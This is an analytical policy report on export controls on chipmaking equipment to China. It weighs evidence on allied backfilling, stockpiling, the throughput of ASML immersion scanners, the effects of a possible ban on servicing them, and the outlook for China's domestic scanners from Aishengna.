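The economists used monthly export data from January 2017 to August 2024 for the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, though the records for some Asian exporters stop earlier. The data cover 32 customs codes: 17 for equipment, 13 for chips and related products, and two for wafers and chemicals. They examined four rounds of American controls that applied to China as a whole, in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023. Only the last two restricted equipment, and each affected five of the 17 equipment codes.

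The triple-difference method compares exports before and after a control, to China and to other destinations, and of restricted and unrestricted products. Suppose Japan's exports of a restricted type of machine double to China and stay flat elsewhere, while its exports of unrestricted products grow by 20 percent to China and stay flat elsewhere. Dividing 2 by 1.2 removes the general growth in trade with China, so the estimated effect of the control is a 67 percent increase.

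The actual estimate for the six exporters other than the United States was almost the same. Their equipment exports to China rose by 66 percent (e^β − 1, with an estimated coefficient β of 0.508), or about $11.45 billion a year. The economists equate this with a 13 percent export subsidy, assuming that a 1 percent change in cost changes trade by 5 percent.

| Exporter | Estimated change in restricted equipment exports to China |
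|---|---|
| EU | +139% |
| Singapore | +94% |
| Japan | +65% |
| South Korea | No statistically significant change |
| Malaysia | No statistically significant change |
| Taiwan | −38% |
| United States | No statistically significant change |

The October 2022 controls raised equipment exports from the six by 28 percent, and the November 2023 controls raised them by 74 percent. The increase was small at first and grew after about eight months. The economists' preferred estimate is that American chip exports to China fell by 22 percent, but this result was only weakly significant.

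Bonnet and colleagues conclude that unilateral controls had unintended effects and that governments might do better to coordinate. It is well established that China's equipment imports nearly doubled in the year to December 2023, but much less clear that American controls caused the increase or that foreign machines replaced American ones.

If foreign firms had replaced American suppliers, American equipment exports should have fallen. The study found no significant fall. China seems to have bought more equipment overall, and most of the additional machines came from outside the United States.

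The result for the EU is the largest, but it fits the backfilling argument worst. ASML dominates the EU's equipment exports, and its scanners can't replace any machine that American companies make. A Chinese factory that loses access to an American deposition machine, for example, can't use a scanner instead. Customs codes don't separate these machines, because a single code covers nearly all chipmaking equipment, whether it prints, etches or deposits.

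Part of Singapore's 94 percent increase probably comes from American toolmakers that manufacture there and are replacing their own exports from the United States. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* finds that the three largest American toolmakers' sales to China were 1.1 times U.S. exports of chipmaking tools to China in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024. Roughly two thirds of these companies' Chinese sales in 2024 therefore shipped from other countries.

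In Japan, Tokyo Electron and others make machines that compete with American ones. The 65 percent increase there could reflect backfilling, but it could also reflect a general boom in Chinese factory building. The method removes the effect of a boom only if the boom raises demand for restricted and unrestricted products equally. A new chip factory needs many deposition and etching machines, whereas the unrestricted products in the sample include fans and vacuum pumps, which other industries also buy. When the economists allowed for changes in China's demand for broader groups of products, their estimate fell from 66 to 37 percent. They found no difference in trends before the controls, but a boom could have started at about the same time as the controls.

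The study also provides little evidence on whether allied controls work. The largest effect it measures came after the American rules of November 2023, when the Japanese and first Dutch controls were already in force. Its data end in August 2024, a week before the Dutch extended their controls to the scanners China was buying in the largest numbers.

### Buying ahead of the next rule

Another explanation for the increase, from CSIS, is that Chinese companies bought early because they expected further restrictions. Its earlier paper, *Balancing the Ledger*, says they went on a "shopping spree" for Dutch and Japanese equipment in the months before those countries' rules took full effect. The Dutch government's letter to parliament had given buyers almost six months' notice.

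The later CSIS paper supports this with company accounts and executives' statements. Every year from 2016 to 2024, the three big American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere. ASML, Tokyo Electron and the Japanese test equipment maker Advantest also did better in China than in other markets. In July 2024, the heads of ASML and ASM International told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought and would probably buy less soon. A Lam Research executive said the same customers were building up stocks. CSIS infers that many machines had not yet been installed.

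This evidence further weakens the backfilling argument, because American companies' Chinese revenue was growing while foreign rivals were supposedly taking it. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, another CSIS report, Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich argue instead that toolmakers from third countries used the American controls to win business in China. Two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded that report. Both accounts can be true if American firms lost sales of particular machines while the whole market grew, but company-wide revenue figures cannot show which machines those were.

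Stockpiling should be followed by a drop in purchases, because a company that buys three years' worth of scanners in one year has little reason to buy many in the next two. ASML's executives expected such a drop, but China's purchases fell only from €8.9 billion in 2024 to €8.1 billion in 2025. In October 2026, Fouquet said demand was still strong and that new Chinese factories would support it in 2027 and beyond. Stockpiling therefore explains the timing of the surge better than its size. Most of the machines probably went into factories that China intended to build anyway, unless buyers have spent three years in a row preparing for the next restriction. The threat of new American legislation gives them some reason to do so.

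CSIS also argues that the controls changed what China bought more than how much. Chinese chipmakers turned from advanced production to older generations and bought larger amounts of less sophisticated equipment. This is the most favourable reading of the sales figures for allied policy. It depends on the machines staying in the factories that ordered them, because an NXT:1980i in a 28 nm plant can physically print 7 nm layers.

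### From scanners to wafers

How much it matters if some machines do not stay there depends on how many wafers one scanner can process. The calculation needs only three numbers: the wafers the scanner exposes in an hour, the share of the year it spends doing so, and the number of times each wafer has to pass through it. A month has 730 hours on average, so

wafers per month = 730 × wafers per hour × share of time in use / passes per wafer

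If a lithography machine processes 250 wafers an hour and runs 70 percent of the time, and each wafer needs 35 passes, the machine can support output of 3,650 finished wafers a month (730 hours × 250 × 0.70 / 35).

The first assumption is low for a new machine. ASML rates the NXT:2100i at 295 wafers an hour and Nikon rates its best model at 280, but factories run more slowly when a layer needs a higher dose of light. The 35 passes are close to the 34 patterning steps that Tom's Hardware gives for 7 nm chips made without EUV. The American Enterprise Institute describes a dozen or so critical layers with two to four exposures each, or about 24 to 48 passes.

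The 70 percent is the least certain of the three figures, because chipmakers do not publish it. Scanners stop for maintenance, for test wafers, and when earlier machines in the production line fall behind. A mature factory might do better, and one without support from the scanner maker's engineers might do much worse.

| Case | Wafers per hour | Time in use | Passes | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
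| Starting case | 250 | 70% | 35 | 3,650 |
| Faster scanner | 295 | 70% | 35 | 4,310 |
| Frequent stoppages | 250 | 50% | 35 | 2,610 |
| Fewer passes | 250 | 70% | 24 | 5,320 |
| More passes | 250 | 70% | 48 | 2,660 |
| Everything unfavourable | 250 | 50% | 48 | 1,900 |
| Everything favourable | 295 | 85% | 24 | 7,630 |

The result varies by a factor of four, but a single scanner is valuable even in the lowest case. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 large AI dies (the pieces of silicon that become chips) of 650 square millimetres each. If only 20 percent work, each wafer yields 16 working dies. One scanner could therefore support about 700,000 working dies a year in the starting case, or 365,000 in the least favourable case.

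A factory would need more than one scanner, if only to have spares. The calculation shows how much each machine would contribute to a larger line, provided the line has enough of everything else.

### What SMIC and Huawei have made

In 2023, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a chip made on SMIC's 7 nm process. According to CSIS, SMIC made the chip with ASML's DUV scanners and with American tools that it had been able to buy despite the controls. Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice president who had championed immersion lithography, said that October that SMIC should be able to reach 5 nm with the same equipment. The American Enterprise Institute's account of SMIC's 5 nm process suggests that Lin was right about what the equipment could do, but that yields as low as 20 percent make the chips expensive to produce.

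SMIC does not publish its output or yields at these nodes, so estimates of China's AI chip production come from outsiders and differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second counts dies rather than finished chips, and Huawei's larger Ascend chips contain two dies each.

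Neither total would take many scanners to produce. If all of Kessler's 200,000 chips had two dies, Huawei needed 400,000 working dies. At 16 working dies per wafer, that is 25,000 wafers a year, a little over half of one scanner's output in the starting case. The 1.6 million dies would take 100,000 wafers a year, which would need two or three scanners, or between four and five if every assumption is unfavourable. The 20 percent yield assumed here is for the 5 nm process. Yields at 7 nm are presumably better, which would reduce the number of wafers and scanners needed.

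SMIC owned more than a hundred DUV scanners before the allied rules took effect, and China as a whole has bought at least 175 immersion scanners since the start of 2023. The number of immersion scanners is very unlikely to be what limits China's production of AI chips, even though most of the scanners in China are used for older chips and SMIC's advanced lines also make phone processors.

Yield is a more likely limit. Raising it from 20 to 60 percent would triple the number of working chips without any more scanners. Lithography affects yield through overlay, so the Dutch restriction on the NXT:2000i and later models could reduce China's output of AI chips even if the country has plenty of older immersion machines. But yield also depends on etching, deposition and inspection, where American and Japanese equipment matters more than Dutch. In February 2023, SMIC warned that mass production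 at a new $7.6 billion plant could be delayed by one or two quarters because it was having difficulty getting key equipment. The first allied controls took effect five months later, so the missing equipment was probably American.

Memory also limits how many AI chips China can make. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of DRAM dies placed next to the processor, and the United States has restricted exports of this memory to China since December 2024. A Chinese company with enough processors but too little of this memory cannot finish its AI chips, even if SMIC gets more scanners.

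Bonnet and colleagues also looked at China's overall chip production and found no large or lasting decline after the American controls. China's share of world output rose by as much as 18 percentage points during 2023. New factories could hardly account for all of that increase in one year, and production cuts by memory makers elsewhere probably contributed. The figure combines all generations of chips, so China could still have had severe difficulties at 7 nm.

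### What the delay cost

Japan's controls came nine months after the American ones. The first Dutch controls came eleven months after the American ones, and the Dutch extension to the NXT:1970i and 1980i came almost two years after them. Based on the minimum figures, and assuming deliveries were spread evenly through 2024, China received at least 80 immersion scanners between the start of 2023 and that extension.

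If the factories had used five of those 80 machines for 7 nm chips, they could have supported around 18,000 wafers a month in the starting case, more than twice what Huawei's plan for 2026 required. Even a few machines were therefore enough to matter, and later rules could not take them back. The delay probably did the most harm before September 2023, when Chinese buyers could still get the NXT:2000i and its successors without a Dutch licence. Those machines offer better overlay, which is what SMIC most needs.

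An earlier Dutch rule might not have kept the other machines out, though. China received about as many immersion scanners in 2025, when they needed licences, as in 2024, when the older models did not need them for most of the year. If the same officials had applied the same policy two years earlier, they would probably have approved many of the same sales to plants making older chips. Because of the delay, the allies lost a chance to ask where each machine was going. How useful that would have been depends on whether they could have told a plant that would keep making 28 nm chips from one that was about to move to 7 nm.

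## Servicing and spare parts for machines already in China

A Dutch or Japanese licence requirement can stop a scanner from leaving the country, but it does not affect machines already in Chinese factories. The American Enterprise Institute argues that those machines could run indefinitely if ASML keeps maintaining them. ASML still maintains them, because Dutch law requires licences for controlled parts and technology but does not forbid the maintenance itself. Whether the allies could shrink China's existing capacity by withdrawing their engineers and parts depends on how much the machines need that support.

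### How many machines China has

Two figures circulate, about 1,400 machines and about 350, and they count different things.

The larger figure comes from Shen Bo, ASML's president for China, who said in TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023) that the company would have installed nearly 1,400 machines there by the end of 2023, counting from its first delivery in 1988. The total includes measuring machines and scanners for very old chips, and some of the machines may no longer be running. It is also out of date, since ASML sold about €17 billion of machines to China in the following two years.

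ASML does not say how many of the 1,400 are lithography machines. The guess of fewer than 600 in Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)* (2023) deserves little weight, because Tom's Hardware mistook ASML's target of 600 machines a year in worldwide capacity for a forecast of its machines in China.

The smaller figure covers only immersion scanners. Shilov (2026) reported 343 of them in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, including 270 ASML machines that can make 7 nm chips. The count probably comes from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft. *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) described the centre's September analysis of China's scanner purchases on the same day as Shilov's article. The other 73 machines are presumably older ASML models and Nikon machines. The anonymous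 engineer @lithos_graphein estimates the fleet at about 350 scanners worth more than $25 billion, or roughly $71 million each.

The count of 343 fits the sales record. By the estimates in the previous section, ASML sold China 175 to 242 immersion scanners from 2023 to 2025. The remaining 101 to 168 would be ASML's sales before 2023 and in 2026, plus all of Nikon's, which is plausible given how many scanners SMIC already owned before the allied rules.

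### What keeps a scanner working

ASML stations engineers full time in its customers' factories, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a 2026 article in a newsletter on Chinese technology. The engineers maintain and calibrate the machines, replace worn parts and repair breakdowns. Customers often call them at two or three in the morning, Shen said, because every minute of lost production costs money. The table lists the main tasks. Its six-month interval comes from the American Enterprise Institute, and its laser interval comes from the calculation below.

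| Task | Who does it | How often | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning, checks and recalibration | Factory staff and ASML's local engineers | Continually | Overlay and focus drift, and fewer chips work |
| Specialised maintenance | ASML, often on site | About every six months | Wear builds up and breakdowns become more likely |
| Replacing laser parts | ASML engineers, with parts from Cymer or Gigaphoton | Perhaps once or twice a year | The light becomes unsteady, then the machine stops |
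| Replacing lenses and other optics | ASML, with parts from Zeiss | Rarely | Distortions that software can only partly correct |
| Software corrections and upgrades | ASML, on site or remotely | As needed | The machine runs but does not improve |
| Major repairs | Specialist teams, some from abroad | Unpredictably | The machine stays down |

The laser probably sets the tightest limit. It makes light by sending electrical discharges through a gas containing fluorine. The fluorine corrodes the chamber, and every discharge wears down the electrodes. An immersion scanner's laser fires about 6,000 pulses a second, or about 63 billion a year if it runs a third of the time. At that rate, a chamber that lasted 50 billion pulses would need replacing after nine or ten months.

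Accounts differ on how much attention a scanner needs. The Vandenberg Coalition's *PRIMER* (2026), which supports the MATCH Act, describes "constant servicing". But Lithos Graphien, apparently the same engineer as @lithos_graphein, wrote in the 2023 article *Litho World & Commerce* that ASML's immersion scanners are available more than 97 percent of the time and can run for months without intervention. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the first concerns a fleet and the second a single machine. If each scanner needs maintenance every six months, a fleet of 343 needs almost two visits a day.

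The 97 percent availability figure also depends on ASML's help. Lithos Graphien wrote that a large team of engineers arrives within hours of a serious breakdown. A scanner that runs for 90 days and then takes three days to repair is available 97 percent of the time. If the repair takes a month because nobody has the part, availability falls to 75 percent, and if it takes three months, to 50 percent. A scanner whose time in use falls from 70 to 50 percent loses more than a quarter of its output.

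Output can also fall while every machine is running. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that SMIC's 7 nm process has a defect density of about 0.14, presumably per square centimetre, roughly double TSMC's figure for comparable processes. In the simplest model, the share of chips that work is

yield = e^(−chip area × defect density)

For a large AI die of 6.5 square centimetres, that gives a yield of 40 percent. If poor maintenance doubled the defects, the yield would drop to 16 percent and the factory would lose 60 percent of its working chips. Overlay errors do not behave exactly like random defects, so the model is only a rough guide. But the largest dies, including AI processors, would lose the most yield.

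### The case for ending service

A servicing ban could reduce the chipmaking capacity China already has, whereas a sales ban limits how fast that capacity can grow. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect all the affected machines to be inoperable within a year. It says it is unclear what China could do if its ASML scanners failed, and that their failure might end advanced chipmaking in China for some years.

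The article does not name the experts or give their reasoning. The laser calculation makes a year plausible for a busy scanner that gets no replacement parts. A year is less plausible for the whole fleet, because factories could take parts from some scanners to keep others running.

If China kept only 13 of the 270 ASML machines running, those 13 could process 34,000 wafers a month even at 50 percent use. That is around four times what Huawei's plan for 1.6 million AI dies in 2026 required. The other 257 machines would supply parts. If their laser chambers were half worn on average, and each working scanner used up the equivalent of one or two new chambers a year, the chambers would last five to ten years. Other parts might run out much sooner, some of the machines would be in the wrong factories, and their owners would have to give them up. Still, AI processors need so few scanners that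 a government willing to sacrifice production of other chips could keep making them for a long time.

Production of ordinary chips would therefore probably fall first. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that suddenly ending ASML's deliveries or servicing would cut production at CXMT and YMTC, China's two dominant memory makers, and raise prices during a worldwide shortage. American buyers would pay more too. But losing DRAM capacity could also worsen the memory shortage that already holds back China's AI chips.

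Supporters of a ban also consider it unfair that ASML and Tokyo Electron are allowed to do servicing work that American companies are barred from doing. Servicing can account for up to a quarter of a toolmaker's income, according to ChinaTalk. ASML earned €5.62 billion worldwide from servicing and upgrades in 2023, although Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt* could not say how much of it came from advanced machines at SMIC. American toolmakers have less reason to accept their own restrictions while competitors keep this business, though the unfairness is not evidence of how well a ban would work.

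Washington has been pressing the Netherlands since at least April 2024 to ban ASML from servicing machines it sold in China before the Dutch controls (Lim, 2024, *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools*). That August, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government would not renew ASML's licences to maintain its best immersion scanners in China and supply spare parts for them (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China*). Yet in 2026 both ChinaTalk and the American Enterprise Institute described ASML as still servicing immersion scanners there, so any Dutch restriction has fallen well short of a general ban.

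### Who could replace ASML's engineers and parts

Most of the people who maintain ASML's machines in China would stay if the company left. ASML expected to have more than 1,600 employees there by the end of 2023, up from about 500 in early 2018. It also expected to have 12 warehouses and logistics centres, a training centre and a repair centre. ChinaTalk says that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire Chinese field engineers locally instead of sending Dutch or Japanese ones, and that toolmakers also commonly use subcontractors. Chinese factories could hire the same people at higher pay.

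Those engineers could handle routine work but might struggle with more unusual problems. ASML sends specialists from abroad for some tasks. Its job advertisements also require applicants to be legally permitted to use U.S.-controlled technology, so local staff may not know every part of the machine equally well. After a ban, they could not get new parts from ASML or call colleagues in the Netherlands about unfamiliar faults.

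Spare parts would be harder to replace than service staff. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear whether Cymer or Gigaphoton could still deliver lasers if ASML could no longer service the scanners. The U.S. can restrict Cymer directly. But if Japan let Gigaphoton keep selling, a Dutch servicing ban would not cut off lasers, which are probably the parts that wear out fastest. Japan therefore matters much more for maintaining ASML's scanners than Nikon's small sales suggest.

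China also has its own laser maker, Beijing RSLaser, which might supply replacements. Even a less steady laser than Cymer's could keep a scanner useful for older chips. ChinaTalk also reports that unauthorised sellers of spare parts are common across the industry and that some work from leaked designs. Lenses are harder to get because Zeiss works exclusively with ASML, but they need replacing far less often.

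The American Enterprise Institute cites reports that Chinese engineers have replaced some of ASML's software with their own tools for making 7 nm chips on older ASML equipment, despite American controls on software for this purpose. ChinaTalk concludes that the factories would not stop suddenly. A gradual decline seems most likely, with longer stoppages and lower yields. Its speed would depend largely on the supply of laser parts.

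### The American withdrawal after October 2022

The United States has already tried something similar. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP (which Moolenaar chairs), explains that the U.S. restriction on Americans who support advanced chip production in China also covers servicing machines already in a factory. From October 2022, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA could no longer freely maintain their machines in SMIC's advanced plants.

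SMIC has nevertheless continued to make 7 nm chips since the engineers withdrew, though it could have made some of those in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro before then. This continued production is evidence against the idea that advanced factories stop within a year of losing a supplier's engineers.

The withdrawal was also incomplete. According to SemiAnalysis, Lam could legally ship an etching chamber to an advanced Chinese factory from its Malaysian plant, though not from its American ones, provided no Americans helped make, sell, install or service it. A U.S. rule in December 2024 closed most of this route. Applied Materials later had to stop maintenance for some Chinese customers, which it had evidently continued after 2022. Stopping cost it $400 million in revenue in fiscal 2025, according to a Bloomberg report cited by TrendForce. Chinese factories therefore lost American support in stages and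 had time to prepare.

The loss of servicing may still have done some damage to China's chipmaking. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China's capacity for advanced logic chips had grown only modestly since the United States restricted SMIC in 2020 and chipmaking equipment in 2022, but the shortage of new machines could explain this as easily as the loss of servicing.

Etching and deposition machines are also easier to replace than scanners. ChinaTalk judges Chinese versions to be at or near the level that advanced production requires. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* likewise reports that China has succeeded with those machines but makes very few immersion scanners. A factory that cannot repair an American etching machine may be able to buy a Chinese one, but it has little chance of finding a Chinese replacement for an ASML scanner.

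ASML also reportedly withdrew its American staff from work for Chinese customers. In 2024 Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, said that ASML could still service the restricted scanners, "but not with U.S. content", and that this affected a limited number of machines. SMIC's 7 nm production continued under those conditions. American withdrawal alone therefore does little to stop the scanners as long as ASML's other engineers keep servicing them. A matching Dutch ban would add far more to the controls on these scanners than to those on machines made by American companies.

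### The warning that a ban would teach China to build scanners

The strongest opposition to a servicing ban comes from the engineer @lithos_graphein, who thinks it would give China the technology it is meant to withhold. ASML would have to abandon its parts and service contracts and leave behind about 350 machines full of closely guarded technology. The engineer compares this to flying 350 B-21 stealth bombers into China and leaving them there.

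Shanghai Aishengna, the state-owned company that has begun building immersion scanners, could then take over the servicing and study the machines part by part. The engineer worries even more about the data the scanners generate, which ASML uses to improve each new design and which even the factories running the machines cannot see. With the data, the argument goes, a Chinese toolmaker could learn to develop scanners as well as copy them, and would eventually build the models that governments now restrict. China could then expand advanced production without Western machines, and nobody could reverse the loss.

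The engineer also sees no need to take that risk, because China's present machines will produce increasingly outdated chips, so waiting favours the United States. Other controls could limit advanced production while keeping ASML in charge of its technology, though the article leaves the details to a sequel.

Chinese firms own their scanners, and no Dutch or American official can stop them from dismantling one. According to TrendForce, China reportedly built a prototype EUV machine by reverse-engineering older ASML equipment. ASML was still servicing machines in China at the time. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says the prototype will reportedly not be commercially viable before 2030. Engineers can learn the shape of a lens by taking a machine apart, for example, but not how Zeiss polishes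 it.

ASML's presence discourages factories from opening up working scanners, because a factory that did so would risk losing support for all its machines. A ban on servicing would remove that deterrent. The factory would also have to study the parts that fail most often to keep producing chips.

The argument about data is more serious, but ASML's departure would not make the data readable. If factories cannot see the data now, on machines in their own buildings, ASML's software must be hiding it. Chinese engineers would still have to break that protection, which they could attempt today, although a ban would give them a stronger motive and remove the fear of losing ASML's support. The data would also help most with a close copy of ASML's design, because the lens and stages in a different scanner have different errors.

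The warning is hard to reconcile with the prediction that the machines would fail within a year, because a stopped scanner produces no operating data. If the fleet failed quickly, China would lose a lot of production and its toolmakers would have little time to learn. If the scanners lasted for years on improvised repairs, the ban would do less damage to chip production and Aishengna would have much longer to study them. The evidence on lasers and local engineers suggests a slow decline, which makes the warning more credible and weakens the case for the ban.

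Servicing can help Chinese toolmakers too. Chiu (2026) argues in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that continued allied and American servicing speeds up the development of China's immersion scanners, which are not yet ready for production. The House committee expects Chinese factories to use their foreign machines to help SiCarrier, a state-owned toolmaker with close links to Huawei. A well-maintained production line is a good place to test a new scanner because engineers can print one layer on an ASML machine and the next on the Chinese one, then measure how well the layers align. SMIC has reportedly been testing a DUV prototype from a SiCarrier subsidiary.

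A ban would gradually take away that test line, but it would leave Chinese toolmakers with customers who had no other supplier. Limiting the ban to factories known to make advanced chips would leave fewer machines for Aishengna to take over and keep ASML in the rest of the market. The American Enterprise Institute prefers to ban servicing for every scanner above a technical threshold, whoever owns it, because an unlisted factory could otherwise maintain its machines and use them to make 7 nm chips.

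## How soon China can build its own immersion scanners

Dutch and Japanese controls on immersion scanners, or on the parts and engineers that keep them running, only work until China can make a good enough scanner itself. The Chinese government planned to have one in production before 2025. A state-owned company reportedly began production in 2026, but only of about five machines, and nobody has published results from a factory.

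### From SMEE to Aishengna

The target comes from a technical roadmap that Beijing published in September 2015 for its Made in China 2025 industrial policy. According to CSIS, the roadmap also called for Chinese companies to supply half of the country's 90 nm lithography machines before 2020 and for domestic production of EUV scanners before 2030.

The main candidate to build a Chinese immersion scanner was Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which the state had supported since 2002. The AI Futures Project describes repeated setbacks at the company. SMEE failed to deliver a dry ArF scanner under one state programme and tried again under another from 2008. It earned about $50 million from a KrF scanner in the early 2010s, then discontinued the machine because few customers wanted it. In 2011 it built a prototype dry ArF scanner for 90 nm chips, the SSA600.

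Tom's Hardware describes the SSA600 as being in mass production by May 2025, but the AI Futures Project found negligible sales. The second account fits better with Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, in which an executive at a Chinese equipment maker recalls seeing an SMEE scanner that still did not work properly after a year in a customer's factory.

SMEE's immersion scanner, the SSA800, is meant for 28 nm chips. In December 2023 one of the company's shareholders announced that SMEE had succeeded, then deleted the post, and no factory is known to have used the machine. Two years later SMEE won a government contract for a scanner with "800" in its model number, which revived rumours about the SSA800. The contract was for a KrF machine with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay error of 15 nm, more than ten times that of ASML's best immersion scanners.

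Yuliangsheng, a newer company founded in Shanghai in 2022, moved faster. It is affiliated with the Huawei-linked toolmaker SiCarrier. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC had begun testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner. The machine is for 28 nm chips but could reach 7 nm with multipatterning, and most of its parts are Chinese, according to *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool* (van Gerven, 2025). SMIC hoped to use it on production lines from 2027.

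The Information broke the news of production on 27 July 2026 in *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*, which did not name the manufacturer. Reuters, citing one anonymous source, then identified it as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, in a report carried by The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), roughly the price of a dozen ASML immersion scanners. It has taken in teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng and shares an address with Yuliangsheng. The scanner now in production is therefore probably a version of the one SMIC was already testing rather than a separate breakthrough.

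Aishengna plans to build about five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. The first customers are SMIC, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. CXMT particularly needs them because it has no EUV scanners and makes its most advanced DRAM with immersion multipatterning. It is also expanding, from 40,000 wafers a month in 2020 to a projected 350,000 by the end of 2026.

### Delivery, qualification and volume use

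Five machines are too few to call mass production, as several headlines did. After delivery, a scanner must also pass two more stages before it can replace one of ASML's.

| Stage | What has to happen | Progress reported |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The machine reaches the factory and the maker installs it | About five planned for 2026 |
| Qualification | The factory shows that the machine prints good wafers repeatedly on its own production line | Under way; no results published |
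| Volume use | The machine runs day and night at an acceptable yield | None |

Even the first stage is uncertain. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (30 July 2026) reports that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines, but a day earlier Reuters still expected deliveries later in the year. The two outlets may be counting deliveries differently, since Yuliangsheng had reportedly sent three machines to factories for testing by late 2025.

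Qualification can take months, according to ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), and volume use can take far longer. JP Morgan analysts said in July that making a handful of machines is different from making ones that maintain yield, overlay and speed over thousands of wafer runs. In the extreme case of EUV, ASML shipped sample machines in 2006, and chipmakers first used the technology for commercial production in 2019. Immersion is older and better understood, so the wait should be shorter.

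News since July has mostly been forecasts. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (September 2026) still relies on the July reports for its account of production.

Chinese factories at least have a reason to keep using poor domestic machines. Since the end of 2025, the government has required them to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. This does not guarantee customers for the new scanners, although Tom's Hardware concludes that it does. Lithography accounts for about a quarter of spending on chipmaking equipment worldwide, so a factory with a typical mix could import every scanner and still comply if two thirds of its other equipment were Chinese. That would be hard, because the Chinese share of etching and deposition machines had only just passed 40 percent in 2025, but much easier than replacing ASML.

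### How the machines compare with ASML's

Aishengna has published no specifications, so any comparison rests on press reports.

| | Aishengna | ASML |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Said to be enough for 28 nm chips in single exposures; aperture unknown | 38 nm, with an aperture of 1.35 |
| Overlay | Unknown | About 1.3 to 1.5 nm (NXT:2100i) |
| Wafers an hour | Unknown | 295 (NXT:2100i) |
| Reliability | Reportedly worse than ASML's | Available more than 97 percent of the time, by one engineer's account |
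| Foreign parts | Some critical parts from Japan | Lenses from Germany, lasers from the United States or Japan |

The "28 nm" must be the name of a process node, since it is below the 36 nm limit for a single immersion exposure. It indicates that the lens is reasonably good, but it is weak evidence of whether the machine can make 7 nm chips, which depends mainly on overlay.

The best clue to the overlay of Yuliangsheng's scanner is that the Financial Times likened the machine to ASML's NXT:1950i. ASML introduced that model in 2008 or 2009, before the NXT:1965i, which apparently needs no Dutch licence because its overlay is worse than 2.40 nm. The NXT:1950i's overlay is presumably worse than 2.40 nm too. If the comparison is right, China has begun to build a scanner of the kind ASML could export freely, but does not yet have a substitute for any model the allies control.

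The programme's other weakness is its reliance on foreign parts. The Information reported that supplier delays had limited production in 2026, although accounts of the report do not make clear whether those suppliers were Chinese or Japanese. The laser is one likely problem. The leading Chinese maker, Beijing RSLaser, has a 193 nm prototype that fires 4,000 pulses a second and is intended for 90 and 65 nm chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Lasers in modern immersion scanners fire about 6,000 pulses a second. At the same energy per pulse, the Chinese laser would deliver a third less light, so the scanner would have to work more slowly on layers that need a high dose.

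A scanner also needs photoresist and a coater track, the adjoining machine that applies the resist, bakes it and develops the pattern after exposure. Chinese companies supply less than 1 percent of the resist for immersion lithography. Tokyo Electron had 89 percent of the world market for coater tracks in 2022. Its Chinese competitor, Kingsemi, has reached the 28 nm class and is working towards 14 nm.

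Japan could therefore slow the Chinese programme even after the scanners work. Its 2023 list covers coater tracks only for EUV resist, so Tokyo has mostly not used this leverage. But Chinese factories need the same resist for their ASML scanners, even to make ordinary 28 nm chips, so cutting off Aishengna's customers would disrupt much of China's chip industry and lose Japanese chemical companies a large market. Japan could target the programme far more precisely by withholding parts for the scanner, provided its officials can identify them.

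### What forecasters expect

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Chinese government | Immersion scanners in production before 2025 |
| By early 2025 | Christophe Fouquet, ASML | China 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chip technology |
| 2025 | Didier Scemama, Bank of America | Some progress in 5, 10 or 15 years |
| March 2026 | Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | DUV scanners made entirely in China by 2030 |
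| June 2026 | AI Futures Project | Scanners capable of 7 nm in large-scale commercial use between 2032 and 2038, most likely around 2035 |
| September 2026 | UBS | High-volume production in two to five years, or 2028 to 2031 |
| November 2026 | @lithos_graphein | Not by 2030, and perhaps never while ASML keeps selling to China |

DIGITIMES's *ASML CEO signals US advantage as China faces 10~15 year gap* reports Fouquet's estimate. Scemama gave his estimate to Nikkei Asia and stressed that nobody knows the date. He thought a Chinese machine was very unlikely to compete with ASML's but would be "good enough for China".

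Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the forecasts are about different events. Patel's is about where the parts come from, and UBS's is about the number of machines. The AI Futures Project forecasts when factories will use Chinese scanners to make 7 nm chips on a large commercial scale, which is the hardest of the three milestones to reach and the one that matters most for the allied controls.

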